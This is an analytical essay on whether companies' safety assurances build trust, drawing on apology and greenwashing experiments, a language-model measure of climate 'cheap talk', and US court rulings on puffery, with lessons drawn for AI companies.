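The interview experiment resembles the case of AI companies because the reticent applicant also gave an assurance, saying that the firm would have no concerns about her integrity or competence if it hired her. The applicant who apologised and the one who denied everything gave the same assurance, so the experiment can't isolate the assurance's effect. It shows only that the assurance didn't make up for the missing admission after a failure of competence. The chief executive who refused to comment gave no such assurance.

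Companies usually express sympathy when they respond to a crisis. Earlier researchers had often compared apology with denial or silence, so apology may have done better only because it was the one response that showed concern for victims. In *Comparing Apology to Equivalent Crisis Response Strategies* (2008), Coombs and Holladay compared it with sympathy and compensation, and it did no better than either. A company worried about lawsuits could take this as a reason to express sorrow without apologizing. The sympathy response they tested resembles "We are heartbroken by these tragedies," but not an assurance such as "safety is our highest priority," which is about the company rather than the victims.

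### What companies gain from offering a remedy

Several experiments have compared verbal responses with remedies, and the remedies usually worked better. *Making Peace or Holding a Grudge* (Wu and Cui, 2019) describes an experiment with 800 people about an information security crisis. Compensation and corrective action led to more forgiveness than symbolic responses such as apologies.

*Walk the Talk*, by Szanton et al. (2025), reports three studies of responses to acts of prejudice. Making amends had a stronger effect than apologising, and in some cases an apology added nothing once the offender had made amends. An act of prejudice differs from a faulty safeguard, but the result agrees with Wu and Cui's.

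*Administrative justice apologies and the limits of reason giving* describes a survey experiment in which 1,198 members of the public judged a British local authority's apology for a mishandled social care assessment. Expressing regret, accepting responsibility and offering a remedy each increased satisfaction and trust, but giving reasons for the mistake did not help. An apology that only expressed regret would therefore help, but less than one that also accepted responsibility and offered a remedy.

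Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily*, argue that a company's apology works because people give more weight to the sign of reform than to the admission of guilt. This is hard to reconcile with the findings on corruption, unless people find reform more believable after some offences than after others. If Hornsey and colleagues are right, a company could gain trust by announcing a specific change even when it admits fault. An assurance gives people little evidence of reform, less than a commitment such as OpenAI's pledge of parental controls.

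These effects don't depend on people checking whether the company carries out the remedy. In most of these experiments, the remedy is only a sentence in the text that participants read. The results show that a specific promise increases trust at the time, even if the company doesn't intend to keep it.

### How much depends on the reply

How much people blame a company appears to matter more to its reputation than how the company replies. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies based on Coombs's theory that the reply should match the amount of blame. The correlation with reputation was −0.54 for blame and 0.23 for a well-matched reply. Squaring these figures shows that blame could statistically account for about 29 per cent of the variation in reputation, and the reply for about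 5 per cent.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the effect of blame and the effect of the company's reply. Experimenters assign the reply at random, but participants decide how much to blame the company, and those who already dislike it may blame it more. The reply can also change how much people blame the company, so some of the effect attributed to blame may be due to the reply. Still, a correlation of 0.23 suggests that clever wording has a limited effect. That figure also includes replies that concede a great deal, so it doesn't measure the effect of assurances alone.

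*Consumer Trust*, a larger and newer meta-analysis on a related question by Khamitov, Rajavi and colleagues, combined 549 studies published between 1970 and 2020, with 324,834 respondents in 71 countries. Factors related to integrity, such as ethical conduct and reputation, had an average correlation of 0.43 with trust, compared with 0.35 for factors related to reliability, such as quality and competence. This gives companies a reason to talk about their values, but the studies measured consumers' beliefs about companies, not the effects of companies' statements about themselves. Consumers may also describe a company as ethical because they already trust it.

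### What people want from an AI company

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) examines trust in AI developers directly, though not their statements after an incident. The researchers described imaginary companies by five traits with three levels each, giving 243 possible descriptions. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore, recruited through Telegram groups, each graded how much they trusted 40 of these companies. The researchers treated each person's first 13 grades as practice and analysed the other 27, for 16,200 grades in total.

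| Trait | Best level, compared with the worst | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Full explanations of how the technology works, instead of none | +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Sees benefits for society and uses customers' feedback, instead of neither | +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows international industry standards, instead of its own | +0.62 |
| Reliability | Works in many complex settings, instead of only standard ones | +0.14 |
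| Data quality | Small data set designed for the task, instead of a small public one | +0.02 (could be chance) |

Scores would range from about 2.9 for a company with the worst level of every trait to about 7.0 for one with the best. Transparency and benevolence account for most of that difference. Partial transparency added 0.87. When participants had to choose between two companies, each with one strong trait, they picked the transparent one 72 per cent of the time.

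For standards, the lowest level was a company that "adheres to internal standards and guidelines", which fairly describes a safety framework that a company writes and can revise itself. Moving from internal to national standards raised the grade by 0.47, and moving from national to international standards raised it by only another 0.15. People evidently cared more about whether somebody outside the company had set the rules than about how widely the rules applied.

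The experiment presented each company's behavior as fact. One description began "The company provides full explanations", and participants did not have to judge whether this was true. A real company can only claim to be transparent, and listeners may discount the claim. So the experiment shows that people trust companies they believe to be open and responsive, but not that they trust companies that describe themselves that way. Prissé and colleagues go somewhat further when they write that participants trust a company's "official discourse" if its actions support it. Their evidence is that transparency and benevolence together raised the grade by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the descriptions presented both traits as practices and included no official discourse.

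Reliability here meant the range of situations the technology could handle, not how often it hurt someone. None of the 243 companies had a safety record, good or bad, so the low score for reliability can't show that participants care little about safety.

The benefit of openness may also depend on what the company discloses. Prissé and colleagues' participants rewarded full explanations of how a product works, while Kim and colleagues' participants punished an admission of dishonesty. Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 combined a detailed technical account with an admission that the company had compromised on training. The two experiments suggest that the technical account would raise trust and the admission would lower it, but neither shows which effect would be larger.

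### What surveys can add

Surveys capture people's actual opinions of real companies, but they often measure something other than trust. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports on an online poll of 2,012 US adults in March 2026. The non-profit, which ranks companies on their conduct, asked respondents to weigh AI issues against one another instead of giving a general opinion. Their top three priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Respondents also ranked using AI to advance health, education and engineering above worries about jobs and the environment.

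The published results include no figure for trust in AI companies. Just Capital infers that companies would win trust by explaining their safeguards. That is plausible, but the poll had no question about it. Someone can want companies to prevent harm and still disbelieve every company that says it does. The sample also wasn't random, so the usual way of calculating a margin of error doesn't apply.

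Just Capital also reviewed the disclosures of 110 companies, including six that run very large data centres. Only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, the public's top priority, so most had given no assurance about it. By comparison, 27 mentioned human oversight and 37 mentioned customers' privacy.

The results of a survey about trust depend heavily on its wording. Khamitov and colleagues cite a 2023 Gallup poll in which 86 per cent of Americans did not have a lot of confidence in big business. Gallup's answer options include "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" and "very little", so the 86 per cent includes people with some confidence. A question about "trust in AI companies" is even vaguer, because one person may be thinking of the quality of the product and another of whether the company would tell the truth about an accident.

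Even a well-worded survey question, repeated every year, couldn't show how company statements had affected trust. Companies give assurances mostly after bad news, so both affect trust at about the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that trust in a company falls from 40 to 34 per cent in the month when it faces a lawsuit and replies that safety is its highest priority. Without the reply, trust might have fallen to 30 per cent, which would mean the statement helped, or only to 36 per cent, which would mean it did harm. The survey can't show which is true because it doesn't measure what trust would have been without the reply.

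A fall in trust in AI companies could be partly a continuation of a wider decline in trust in brands. Khamitov and colleagues cite market research showing that the share of brands US consumers trusted fell from 44 per cent in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2017, years before ChatGPT came out. Lower trust in AI companies could also reflect worries about jobs, a rival company's behaviour, or people's experience of getting wrong answers from a chatbot.

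### From invented firms to familiar ones

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment, which means the groups differ only in the reply they read. But the settings are much simpler than real life. Participants had usually never heard of the applicant or company, so they judged them almost entirely on the accusation and the reply. People who have used ChatGPT for years, or followed the arguments about OpenAI since 2023, have much more to weigh against one sentence. A real press statement probably has a smaller effect than the replies in these experiments, at least on people who already have firm opinions.

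The experimenters also told participants whether an error would reflect on integrity or competence, which companies and their critics often dispute. In the article about the chief executive's stock, his attackers and defenders agreed on the answer. Meta, xAI and OpenAI have never had such agreement with their critics. Real companies devote much of their replies to persuading people which type of failure it was, and experiments that state the answer leave that part out.

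Another weakness of these studies is that they rely on stated intentions. Students who said they would hire an accountant didn't have to work with her, and they gave up nothing when they changed their minds. Customers may say they have lost trust in a chatbot but keep using it because it is convenient.

Repetition may matter most for AI companies, which have made similar assurances for years. But the experiments on replies to wrongdoing described here exposed people to only one accusation and one reply. In earlier research described by Szanton et al., participants who first read about how common high-profile apologies had become were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying. If assurances work the same way, each one makes people more likely to expect another and less likely to be satisfied by it. In a cooperation experiment mentioned by Kim and colleagues, admitting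 an offence restored cooperation better than denying it when the two sides had dealt with each other only briefly, but denial could work better after a longer relationship.

A test closer to the companies' situation would use a real firm and a real incident, and would randomly assign people to read the news alone, the news with an assurance, or the news with a commitment that has a deadline. Researchers would ask separately about the firm's ability, integrity and benevolence, and would track behavior, such as whether parents turned on the controls or closed the account. They would then need to survey the same people after a second incident, when some would be reading the same assurance again and others would have learned whether the company had met its deadline.

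## What research on greenwashing found about customers and investors

Companies have advertised their concern for the environment for decades, so researchers could study how these claims affect customer satisfaction, sales and borrowing as well as trust. Green claims are similar enough to safety assurances to be worth comparing, but AI models differ from products such as washing machines in ways that limit the comparison.

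### Green claims that nobody contradicts

Green advertising tends to work. *Effects of green messages in advertisements* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combined published experiments and found that green messages had significant effects on people's opinions of the advertisement and the brand, and on their intention to buy. "Significant" here means probably not due to chance, so the effects could still be small. The effects varied with the conditions of each experiment. Journals favor experiments that find an effect, so the combined result probably overstates how well the messages work.

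Research on other kinds of corporate good works has had similar results. *Meta-Analysis on the impact of Corporate Social Responsibility Initiatives on Consumer Attitudes*, by Coelho do Vale, Verga Matos and de Almeida, gathered 744 results from 165 articles, with 67,270 participants, and concluded that such initiatives matter to consumers. *A meta-analysis of antecedents and consequences of green trust* (Chauhan and Goyal, 2024) covered 79 publications and found that people who trust green products also tend to buy them, though some may trust a product because they already buy it.

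A company can gain from a green claim before anyone has checked it, and most customers who see the claim advertised will never read an audit of it.

### When customers learn that conduct fell short

Ioannou, Kassinis and Papagiannakis (2022), in *The Impact of Perceived Greenwashing on Customer Satisfaction*, tested how people respond when the news contradicts a company's claim. They told 415 Americans about an invented maker of household appliances. In a Facebook campaign, the company said "we take the environmental footprint of our operations very seriously" and mentioned policies and objectives for greener products. Some participants then read that a respected independent organisation had rated the company among the best in its industry, and that some of its new products were energy efficient and recyclable. Others read that it was among the worst and had done nothing to make its products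 greener.

Participants who read the bad news rated the company's hypocrisy at 5.28 out of 7, against 2.97 for those who read the good news, a very large difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. Those who read the bad news were also much less willing to buy from the company. But all participants read the same claim, so the experiment can't show how much the claim itself added to the damage. A company that came last in the ratings without having promised anything would presumably have lost customers too.

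Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, varied when a company stated its principles and how it worded them. People saw more hypocrisy when the company stated its principles before acting against them than when it stated them afterward. Perhaps people can take a later statement as a sign that the company means to change. When the statement came first, people saw less hypocrisy if it was abstract than if it was concrete. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to use abstract wording, which is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

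AI companies usually give assurances after an incident, which should draw a milder reaction, but those assurances also precede any later incident. OpenAI made its "highest priority" statement in September 2025 in reply to criticism, and anyone who remembers it when something else goes wrong will see it as a principle the company had already announced.

A company can look hypocritical because it deceives people or merely because it behaves inconsistently, a distinction Wagner, Korschun and Troebs draw in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information*, by Lewin and Warren, reports six studies of how people react online when the news conflicts with a company's claims. It makes a related distinction between falling short of a goal and revealing an ulterior motive, for instance by pledging to fight climate change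 while lobbying against environmental rules. Some scholars expect people to judge the ulterior motive more harshly. If they are right, an AI company would suffer less for missing a deadline than for praising regulation in public and opposing it in private.

Business customers also react to greenwashing. *Would you date a liar?* (Valero-Gil, Suárez-Perales and Ferrón-Vílchez, 2024) reports an experiment in which 125 Spanish managers were less willing to deal with a company they thought was greenwashing. The effect was stronger when the results of the deal were uncertain, and among managers who disliked risk or cared a lot about corporate reputation.

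### A much smaller penalty in real markets

Ioannou and colleagues also studied 202 real US companies between 2008 and 2016. They measured customer satisfaction with an index that scores companies out of 100, based on surveys of about 180,000 customers a year. To measure greenwashing, they used a database of yes-or-no answers about each company. Two questions were about policy: whether the company had a general policy on environmentally friendly products, and whether it had set specific objectives. Three were about implementation, such as whether the company reported at least one product line designed to benefit the environment.

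The greenwashing score is the share of "yes" answers on policy minus the share on implementation. In 2016 the office supplier Staples had a "yes" on one of the two policy items and one of the three implementation items, so its score was 0.5 − 0.33, or 0.17.

In the main analysis, which covered 189 of the companies, a gap of 1 was associated with satisfaction 0.9 points lower than a gap of zero. A gap of 1 is the extreme case, in which a company has both policy items but has implemented nothing. A difference of one standard deviation in the gap (0.27) corresponded to only about a quarter of a point in satisfaction, which had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The link was weaker, and could have been due to chance, when the researchers compared satisfaction with the previous year's gap.

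The experiment and the market probably differ because the experimenters told every participant how the company had actually behaved, which customers often don't know. Only 31 per cent of the participants said they normally receive information about companies' environmental records.

Even the small market effect may not be a punishment for hypocrisy. When Ioannou and colleagues analysed policy and implementation separately, customer satisfaction was 1.35 points lower when a company had both policy items than when it had neither, while implementation made no clear difference. They conclude that customers punish companies for promising too much. But the figures would look much the same if customers were less satisfied with companies that had green policies, whether carried out or not, perhaps because greener products cost more. The implementation items also rely on what companies reported, so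 a company that carried out its policies without reporting it would look like a greenwasher.

A reputation for good products softened the penalty. The researchers estimated that a gap of 1 led to a loss of about 1.8 points for a company with a low reputation and 0.2 points for a company with a high reputation, and the 0.2-point loss could be due to chance. They measured reputation mainly by the value of a company's brands and entered zero where the database had no figure. Their "low" level, one standard deviation below the average, is less than zero, a value no company in the data could have. The estimated loss for a company at zero is nearly the same, at 1.7 points. The comparison is therefore largely between companies with valuable brands on record and companies without them. A second measure, based on executives' and analysts' opinions of companies' innovation and quality, also showed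 a softer penalty for well-regarded companies.

The best-known study of greenwashing and financial performance is Walker and Wan's *The Harm of Symbolic Actions and Green-Washing* (2012), which covers just over 100 Canadian companies in visibly polluting industries. Companies that took more symbolic action, such as announcing plans, performed worse financially, as did companies with a wider gap between symbolic and substantive action. Substantive action had no clear link to financial performance. The results don't establish that symbolic action caused the worse performance, because a company short of money may announce plans it can't afford to carry out.

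### Measuring cheap talk in climate reports

Ioannou and colleagues relied on a database that analysts had compiled by hand. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used a language model to read the companies' own reports. They worked in five steps:

1. They took a general language model and trained it further on about two million paragraphs from climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They called the result ClimateBERT.
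2. They collected 14,584 annual reports for the years 2010 to 2020 from about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index, and used a version of the model to find the paragraphs about climate.
3. A second version identified the paragraphs that contained a commitment. *Climate-Eval* (2025), a collection of tests for such models, defines this label as covering any explicit statement of planned or ongoing climate action.
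4. A third version sorted the commitments into specific ones, with numbers or other details that a reader could verify, and non-specific ones.
5. The researchers divided the number of non-specific commitments by the number of all commitments.

If a report contained 40 commitments and 30 were non-specific, its score would be 0.75. Many of those 30 would probably count as assurances under a stricter definition. The score measures only wording, so a company could break all its precise promises and still score well. A company that made no commitments would have no score.

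The researchers chose annual reports partly because these are legally binding, which gives companies more reason to be accurate. Even so, Bingler and colleagues found that cheap talk rose by almost 80 per cent between 2010 and 2020, while climate commitments overall rose by nearly 20 per cent. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary set of disclosure recommendations had more cheap talk than others. Companies targeted by an investor campaign, Climate Action 100+, had about four to six percentage points less. Because the campaign chose which companies to target, its pressure may not explain the whole difference.

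The evidence linking cheap talk to emissions growth is weaker than the published summary suggests. In slides presenting the work, Bingler and colleagues report no relation between the two over the full period from 2010 to 2020. From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk did increase their total emissions faster, but even then the results for emissions from their own operations and purchased energy were mixed. The later period may be more informative because companies had made more climate commitments by then, but a relation that appears in only part of the data deserves some caution.

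Companies with more negative environmental news also had more cheap talk, which would be consistent with an attempt to repair their reputations. Companies with more cheap talk in one year tended to have more negative news the next, though this link was weak in the larger sample. An investor could treat a high cheap talk score as a warning sign without knowing whether the talk or the bad news came first.

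Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, give a stronger reason for caution. They divided each company's growth in emissions by how often its executives had used climate terms in the previous year's calls with investors. They compared the result with the share of the company's debt that came from banks, using data on 2,707 companies between 2010 and 2021. Banks examine their borrowers closely, so a company whose emissions didn't match its talk might avoid borrowing from them, or banks might avoid lending to it.

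Companies that scored higher on the index, meaning their emissions grew more for each unit of talk, owed a smaller share of their debt to banks, but most of this link came from lasting differences between companies, such as their style of reporting or their usual way of borrowing. When the researchers compared each company with itself in other years, the link shrank by about four-fifths and could have been due to chance. The index also didn't predict a company's borrowing a year later.

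The models in Bingler and colleagues' slides adjust for country, sector and year but not for lasting differences between companies, and their emissions result might also shrink if they did. Ioannou and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and still found a small effect.

### What a measure of AI safety talk would need

A program could sort AI companies' sentences into assurances, public goals and commitments, and calculate what share of their safety talk is vague, but people would have to label examples first. *ClimateBERT-NetZero* (Schimanski, Bingler and colleagues, 2023) used about 3,500 text samples labelled by experts to train a model to recognise just two types of climate target. AI safety promises are more varied, and their wording is less settled.

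The program would also have to distinguish a company's own promises from statements about what others should do. In one test case from *ESGPT*, a company's report quoted a United Nations list of what the world must do to limit warming. All five language models tested wrongly classed the passage as about climate commitments and actions, even though the company had promised nothing. A program could easily make the same mistake with Anthropic's 2026 policy, which sets out the company's own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry.

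Small choices in how researchers combine the labels can also affect the results. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) applied the ClimateBERT models to reports from 828 US companies. It classed a report as "commitment" if more than 40 per cent of its relevant paragraphs contained one, so a report with 39 per cent counted the same as a report with none. As printed, its rule for targets also swaps two labels, so reports that mention only net-zero pledges are labelled as emission reductions, and vice versa. This may be an error in the text rather than the analysis, but readers could catch it only because the paper included the rule.

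Researchers would need dated copies of the texts saved when they were published, since companies edit their websites. The texts would also need to be comparable, which is harder to achieve for AI companies because their safety statements are scattered across blog posts, policies and interviews, while climate researchers have annual reports that appear on a fixed schedule. The frameworks that California, New York and the European Union now require may eventually provide a more regular series.

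Even with perfect labels, researchers would have little data. About a dozen AI companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026. Three years of documents from 12 companies would make 36 observations, compared with the 14,584 reports Bingler and colleagues had. With so few observations, nobody could tell whether vague wording predicted bad conduct or one or two unusual companies had produced the pattern.

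The measure would also have to be compared with what companies do. Audits such as the one by Wang and colleagues could provide part of that comparison, since they record whether there is public evidence that a company kept its promises. But if the audit and the measure both depend on what companies publish, a company that publishes a lot could do well on both.

### The cost to honest companies

Exaggerated green claims can hurt companies that have paid for real improvements, because customers who can't tell true claims from false ones may discount both. Hassani and colleagues found that companies' climate reports had become so alike that they did little to distinguish one company from another. They take this similarity as a sign of imitation, although companies that follow the same reporting guidelines would also produce similar reports.

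Valero-Gil and colleagues cite earlier work in which companies worried that dealing with a greenwasher would damage their own reputation. This applies to business partners and doesn't show that customers also blame honest competitors that have no dealings with the greenwasher.

Honest companies may respond by saying less, which critics call greenhushing. *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2018) studied companies that had earned an environmental or social certification but kept quiet about it to avoid looking hypocritical. The satisfaction data give companies another reason for silence. If policies are associated with lower satisfaction and implementation makes no clear difference, a cautious adviser might recommend implementing policies without announcing them.

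Other AI companies could similarly conclude from the criticism of Anthropic's dropped pause pledge that they should promise less. That would spare them some embarrassment, but it would leave outsiders with fewer promises to check and employees with fewer to quote.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table separates the lessons that seem to apply to AI from those that are still guesses.

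| Finding about environmental claims | Does it carry over to AI safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claims improve attitudes when nobody contradicts them | Probably | People in the Singapore experiment trusted AI companies described as open and benevolent |
| Contrary news leads to charges of hypocrisy | Yes | Critics already quote AI companies' statements against them |
| Abstract promises draw less blame than concrete ones | Conjecture | Nobody has tested it on repeated safety assurances |
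| Customers punish a gap between policy and practice, but only slightly | Conjecture | No comparable record of AI customers exists |
| A reputation for good products softens the penalty | Conjecture | In AI, capability is also a source of danger |
| Vague promises go with worse conduct | Not yet testable | Too few companies and no agreed measure of conduct |
| Fear of accusation makes companies say less | Conjecture | Outsiders can't see what a silent company has done |

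The biggest difference is in measurement. People agree on what they are trying to count when they measure emissions, and the unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, so researchers can compare a company's total with its promises. The totals can still be incomplete or misleading. Hassani and colleagues had no data on indirect emissions from suppliers and customers for 307 of their 828 companies, and Chortareas and colleagues point out that a company can cut its emissions just by selling a factory.

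AI safety has no such unit, and counting incidents instead would reward companies for not looking for them. Anthropic reported a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, and it would have scored better if it had stopped after that search. Narrower claims are easier to measure, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a standard set of conversations, but someone would still have to decide how much that should count relative to the security of the model's weights.

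AI customers may also be less able than appliance buyers to notice a broken promise. Ioannou and colleagues chose to study green products because customers use them, and they expected gaps in other environmental policies to affect satisfaction less. By the same reasoning, parents might punish OpenAI for parental controls that don't work, but few customers would learn that a company had guarded its model weights badly. Many of the people at risk from a stolen model aren't customers, so they can't punish the company by switching to a competitor. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be weakest on the commitments meant to prevent the worst harm.

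The effect of capability is harder to predict. A more capable AI model can do more damage if its safeguards fail, whereas cleaning well doesn't make a washing machine pollute more. If a strong product protects AI companies as strong brands seem to have protected the companies in Ioannou and colleagues' data, customers would be most forgiving of the developers whose broken promises could do the most harm. Business buyers might behave differently. The Spanish managers were most wary of greenwashers when they were unsure how a deal would turn out, and companies that build products on somebody else's AI model are often in that position.

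## How courts and regulators treat safety statements

Customers seldom learn that a company's safety claim was wrong, and those who do may punish the company only slightly. Investors and state officials have more leverage because they can sue and, if a judge lets the case continue, demand the company's internal documents. Most of the rulings so far concern railways, aircraft and cars, but the statements at issue are similar to those AI companies make.

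### Norfolk Southern and the rule on puffery

Under US securities law, investors who sue over a statement must show that it was false or misleading and that it was material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. Statements too general to meet that standard are called puffery, and a judge can dismiss a claim about them without deciding whether they were true.

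In 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials crashed in East Palestine, Ohio. Investors who had bought the railway's debt sued over seven safety statements in the documents used to sell it. A federal judge dismissed the case, and a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal on 27 February 2026 in *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp*.

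The judges classed four of Norfolk Southern's statements, all of them assurances, as puffery. The company had written that its business model was designed to make operations safe, efficient and reliable, that "Safety is a way of life at Norfolk Southern", that it remained committed to protecting its employees, and that safety was "core to our business strategy".

The investors argued that safety claims should meet a higher standard when a company has to carry dangerous goods. The judges answered that this confused a statement's importance with its materiality. The investors also pointed out that competitors made similar statements, which only hurt their case, because the judges took it as further evidence that no investor would take such statements seriously. (Bayes' rule leads to much the same conclusion about statements that nearly every firm makes.)

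The investors also alleged that the railway was making its operations less safe when it made these statements, but this did not help them. Quoting an earlier case, the judges wrote that such statements are too general to be material even if they were "knowingly and verifiably false when made". The judges did not find that Norfolk Southern had lied. At this stage of a lawsuit, judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true, and the investors lost even on that assumption.

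The other three statements mixed assurances with facts. In one, Norfolk Southern wrote that it was dedicated to a safe workplace, which was puffery, and that it featured its "I am Coming Home" safety message prominently in its yards, shops and facilities. The second claim was specific, but nobody alleged that the message was missing from those places. In another, the company described hands-on and simulator training. The investors called its six-week programme a "cram course", which the judges said confirmed that the programme existed. In the last, the company wrote that its board had set up a safety committee in 2020 to review compliance, among other duties. The investors did not allege that the committee was fictitious or had failed to do its work.

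Norfolk Southern could therefore tell investors about its safety signs without legal risk while, according to the complaint, it cut staff and neglected inspections. The judges found no general duty to disclose more about safety just because investors wanted to know.

The decision is a summary order, which lawyers may cite but later judges don't have to follow. However, it applies two published decisions, from 2009 and 2016, that bind federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

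### Statements that survived, and some that nearly did

The Norfolk Southern investors did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Most investors who sue over safety statements use a different section of the law, which covers fraud, and they need evidence of scienter, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the danger that it was.

Boeing's investors sued over 341 statements about its 737 MAX aircraft, one of which crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. On 31 March 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed most of the claims in *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company*. Only 25 statements survived, in whole or in part. The judge dismissed "With safety as our primary focus" as puffery, described claims about a culture of safety as "numbingly familiar to the marketplace", and found even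 "the 737 MAX is safe" immaterial. The investors had found analysts who believed such statements, and a former pilot who said he would fly on the plane tomorrow, but the judge held that only unreasonable investors would find the statements meaningful.

The court allowed the claims about what pilots should do to go forward. After the first crash, Boeing told flight crews to follow existing procedures if a faulty sensor misled the plane's software. According to the complaint, an internal safety board had already concluded that pilots would not know how to respond, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was getting daily updates on the board's work. If that is right, Boeing gave specific advice that its chief executive knew was inadequate.

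Another part of the ruling is more relevant to AI companies. After the crashes, Boeing announced new reporting structures, safety initiatives and safety representatives. The judge agreed with the investors that these announcements were materially misleading to the extent that the structures existed "in name only", because investors would expect real changes after two crashes. The claims failed only because the complaint didn't show that executives knew about the problems in the factories. Investors could make the same argument against an AI company that advertises a powerless safety board, and its executives would find it harder to plead ignorance if they had overruled the board themselves.

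Tesla won on grounds other than puffery. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Elon Musk's claims about self-driving technology. They read Musk as saying that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it, and found no facts in the complaint that contradicted this. They also thought that Tesla's repeated warnings about complex, evolving technology made deliberate deception less likely. This decision isn't precedent either.

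The lower court had distinguished more sharply between Musk's statements, according to Jacobsen and Liu (2026) in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions*. It treated "superhuman" as vague optimism but said investors could sue over references to "objective numbers" on the low likelihood of injury. Jacobsen and Liu also describe a suit against GigaCloud, an online marketplace. The judge dismissed the claims based on "vague corporate-speak" about its technology but let investors sue over its statement that it used AI in logistics, because nine former employees helped to show that people did much of the work by hand.

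### What Cruise said about its cars and its crash

The case against Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi subsidiary, bears most directly on AI. The judge's March 2025 opinion, available on FindLaw as *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, goes through the company's claims one by one. Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". The judge held that investors could reasonably take this to mean that no human helped drive them, which was untrue.

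The judge dismissed this claim because the complaint did not show that Ammann knew how often remote workers stepped in. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) presents the claim as one that survived, but it survived only the question of falsity, which the judge addressed earlier in the same opinion.

The court did let investors proceed against Cruise and two of its other executives over the statement that the cars had reached "Level 4". Under the published engineering standard that defines Level 4, a car must do all the driving itself within its operating conditions and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote workers had directed the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic. Kyle Vogt, Ammann's successor, had received regular reports on both.

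Investors could also sue over what Cruise told reporters after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023. The company said the car had braked and stopped, but left out that it had then started again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Vogt knew this and had insisted on approving every video and media statement. Cruise's lawyers argued that these remarks to the press were unrelated to trading in GM shares. The judge disagreed, because the statements appeared in widely read media and analysts would have used them to value GM.

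That part of the ruling is relevant to any AI company writing a press release after an accident. Saying "We take safety seriously" would probably not make the company liable, but an incomplete account of the accident in the same release could support a fraud claim.

In February 2026 the judge dismissed GM and its executives from the case because they had not made the remaining statements themselves. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), a notice from GM's lawyers, explains the reasoning. At the end of May the investors asked to proceed as a class against the remaining defendants, according to Law360's case page, *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023).

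The table compares the main statements. "Went forward" means only that a judge let the claim continue. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

| Statement | Company | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is a way of life" | Norfolk Southern | Dismissed | Too general |
| Board committee reviews safety compliance | Norfolk Southern | Dismissed | Specific, but no allegation that it was false |
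| Existing procedures are enough for pilots | Boeing | Went forward | Internal findings contradicted it, and the chief executive knew |
| New safety and reporting structures | Boeing | Dismissed | Misleading if nominal, but no sign that executives knew |
| Drivers are safer with the technology | Tesla | Dismissed | No facts to contradict it |
| "Human out of the loop" | Cruise | Dismissed | Plausibly false, but no sign that the speaker knew |
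| "Level 4" autonomy | Cruise | Went forward | Failed a published standard, and executives had the data |
| Car stopped after the collision | Cruise | Went forward | Left out the dragging, and the chief executive knew |

In these cases, companies are at risk when they make statements of fact that someone can check. The statement must describe something that exists or has happened, in words with a definite meaning, and the plaintiffs need detailed evidence that it was false or left out something essential. In a fraud case, they must also show what the speaker knew. Few plaintiffs get their whole complaint past a motion to dismiss. Law360 counted nine rulings on such motions in AI-related investor suits filed from 2023 to mid-2025, and the judges dismissed all or part of every complaint.

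### Suits on behalf of consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, set out its test for deception in the 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was actually deceived. It also presumes that claims about health and safety are material, whereas the judges in the Norfolk Southern case refused to give safety any special weight.

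Puffery is also a defence in consumer law, but some fairly general statements have not qualified as puffery. In 2014 a federal judge let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham over its privacy policy, which said the company protected customers' data with "industry standard practices". That phrase is more specific than "we take your security seriously", because experts can describe what an industry does, but much less specific than a list of safeguards.

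States have similar laws, and several have used them against chatbot makers. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of the words "Built with safety in mind" from OpenAI's material on parental controls, followed by the attorney general's reply, "Not so" (Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026)). OpenAI had kept its commitment to introduce those controls.

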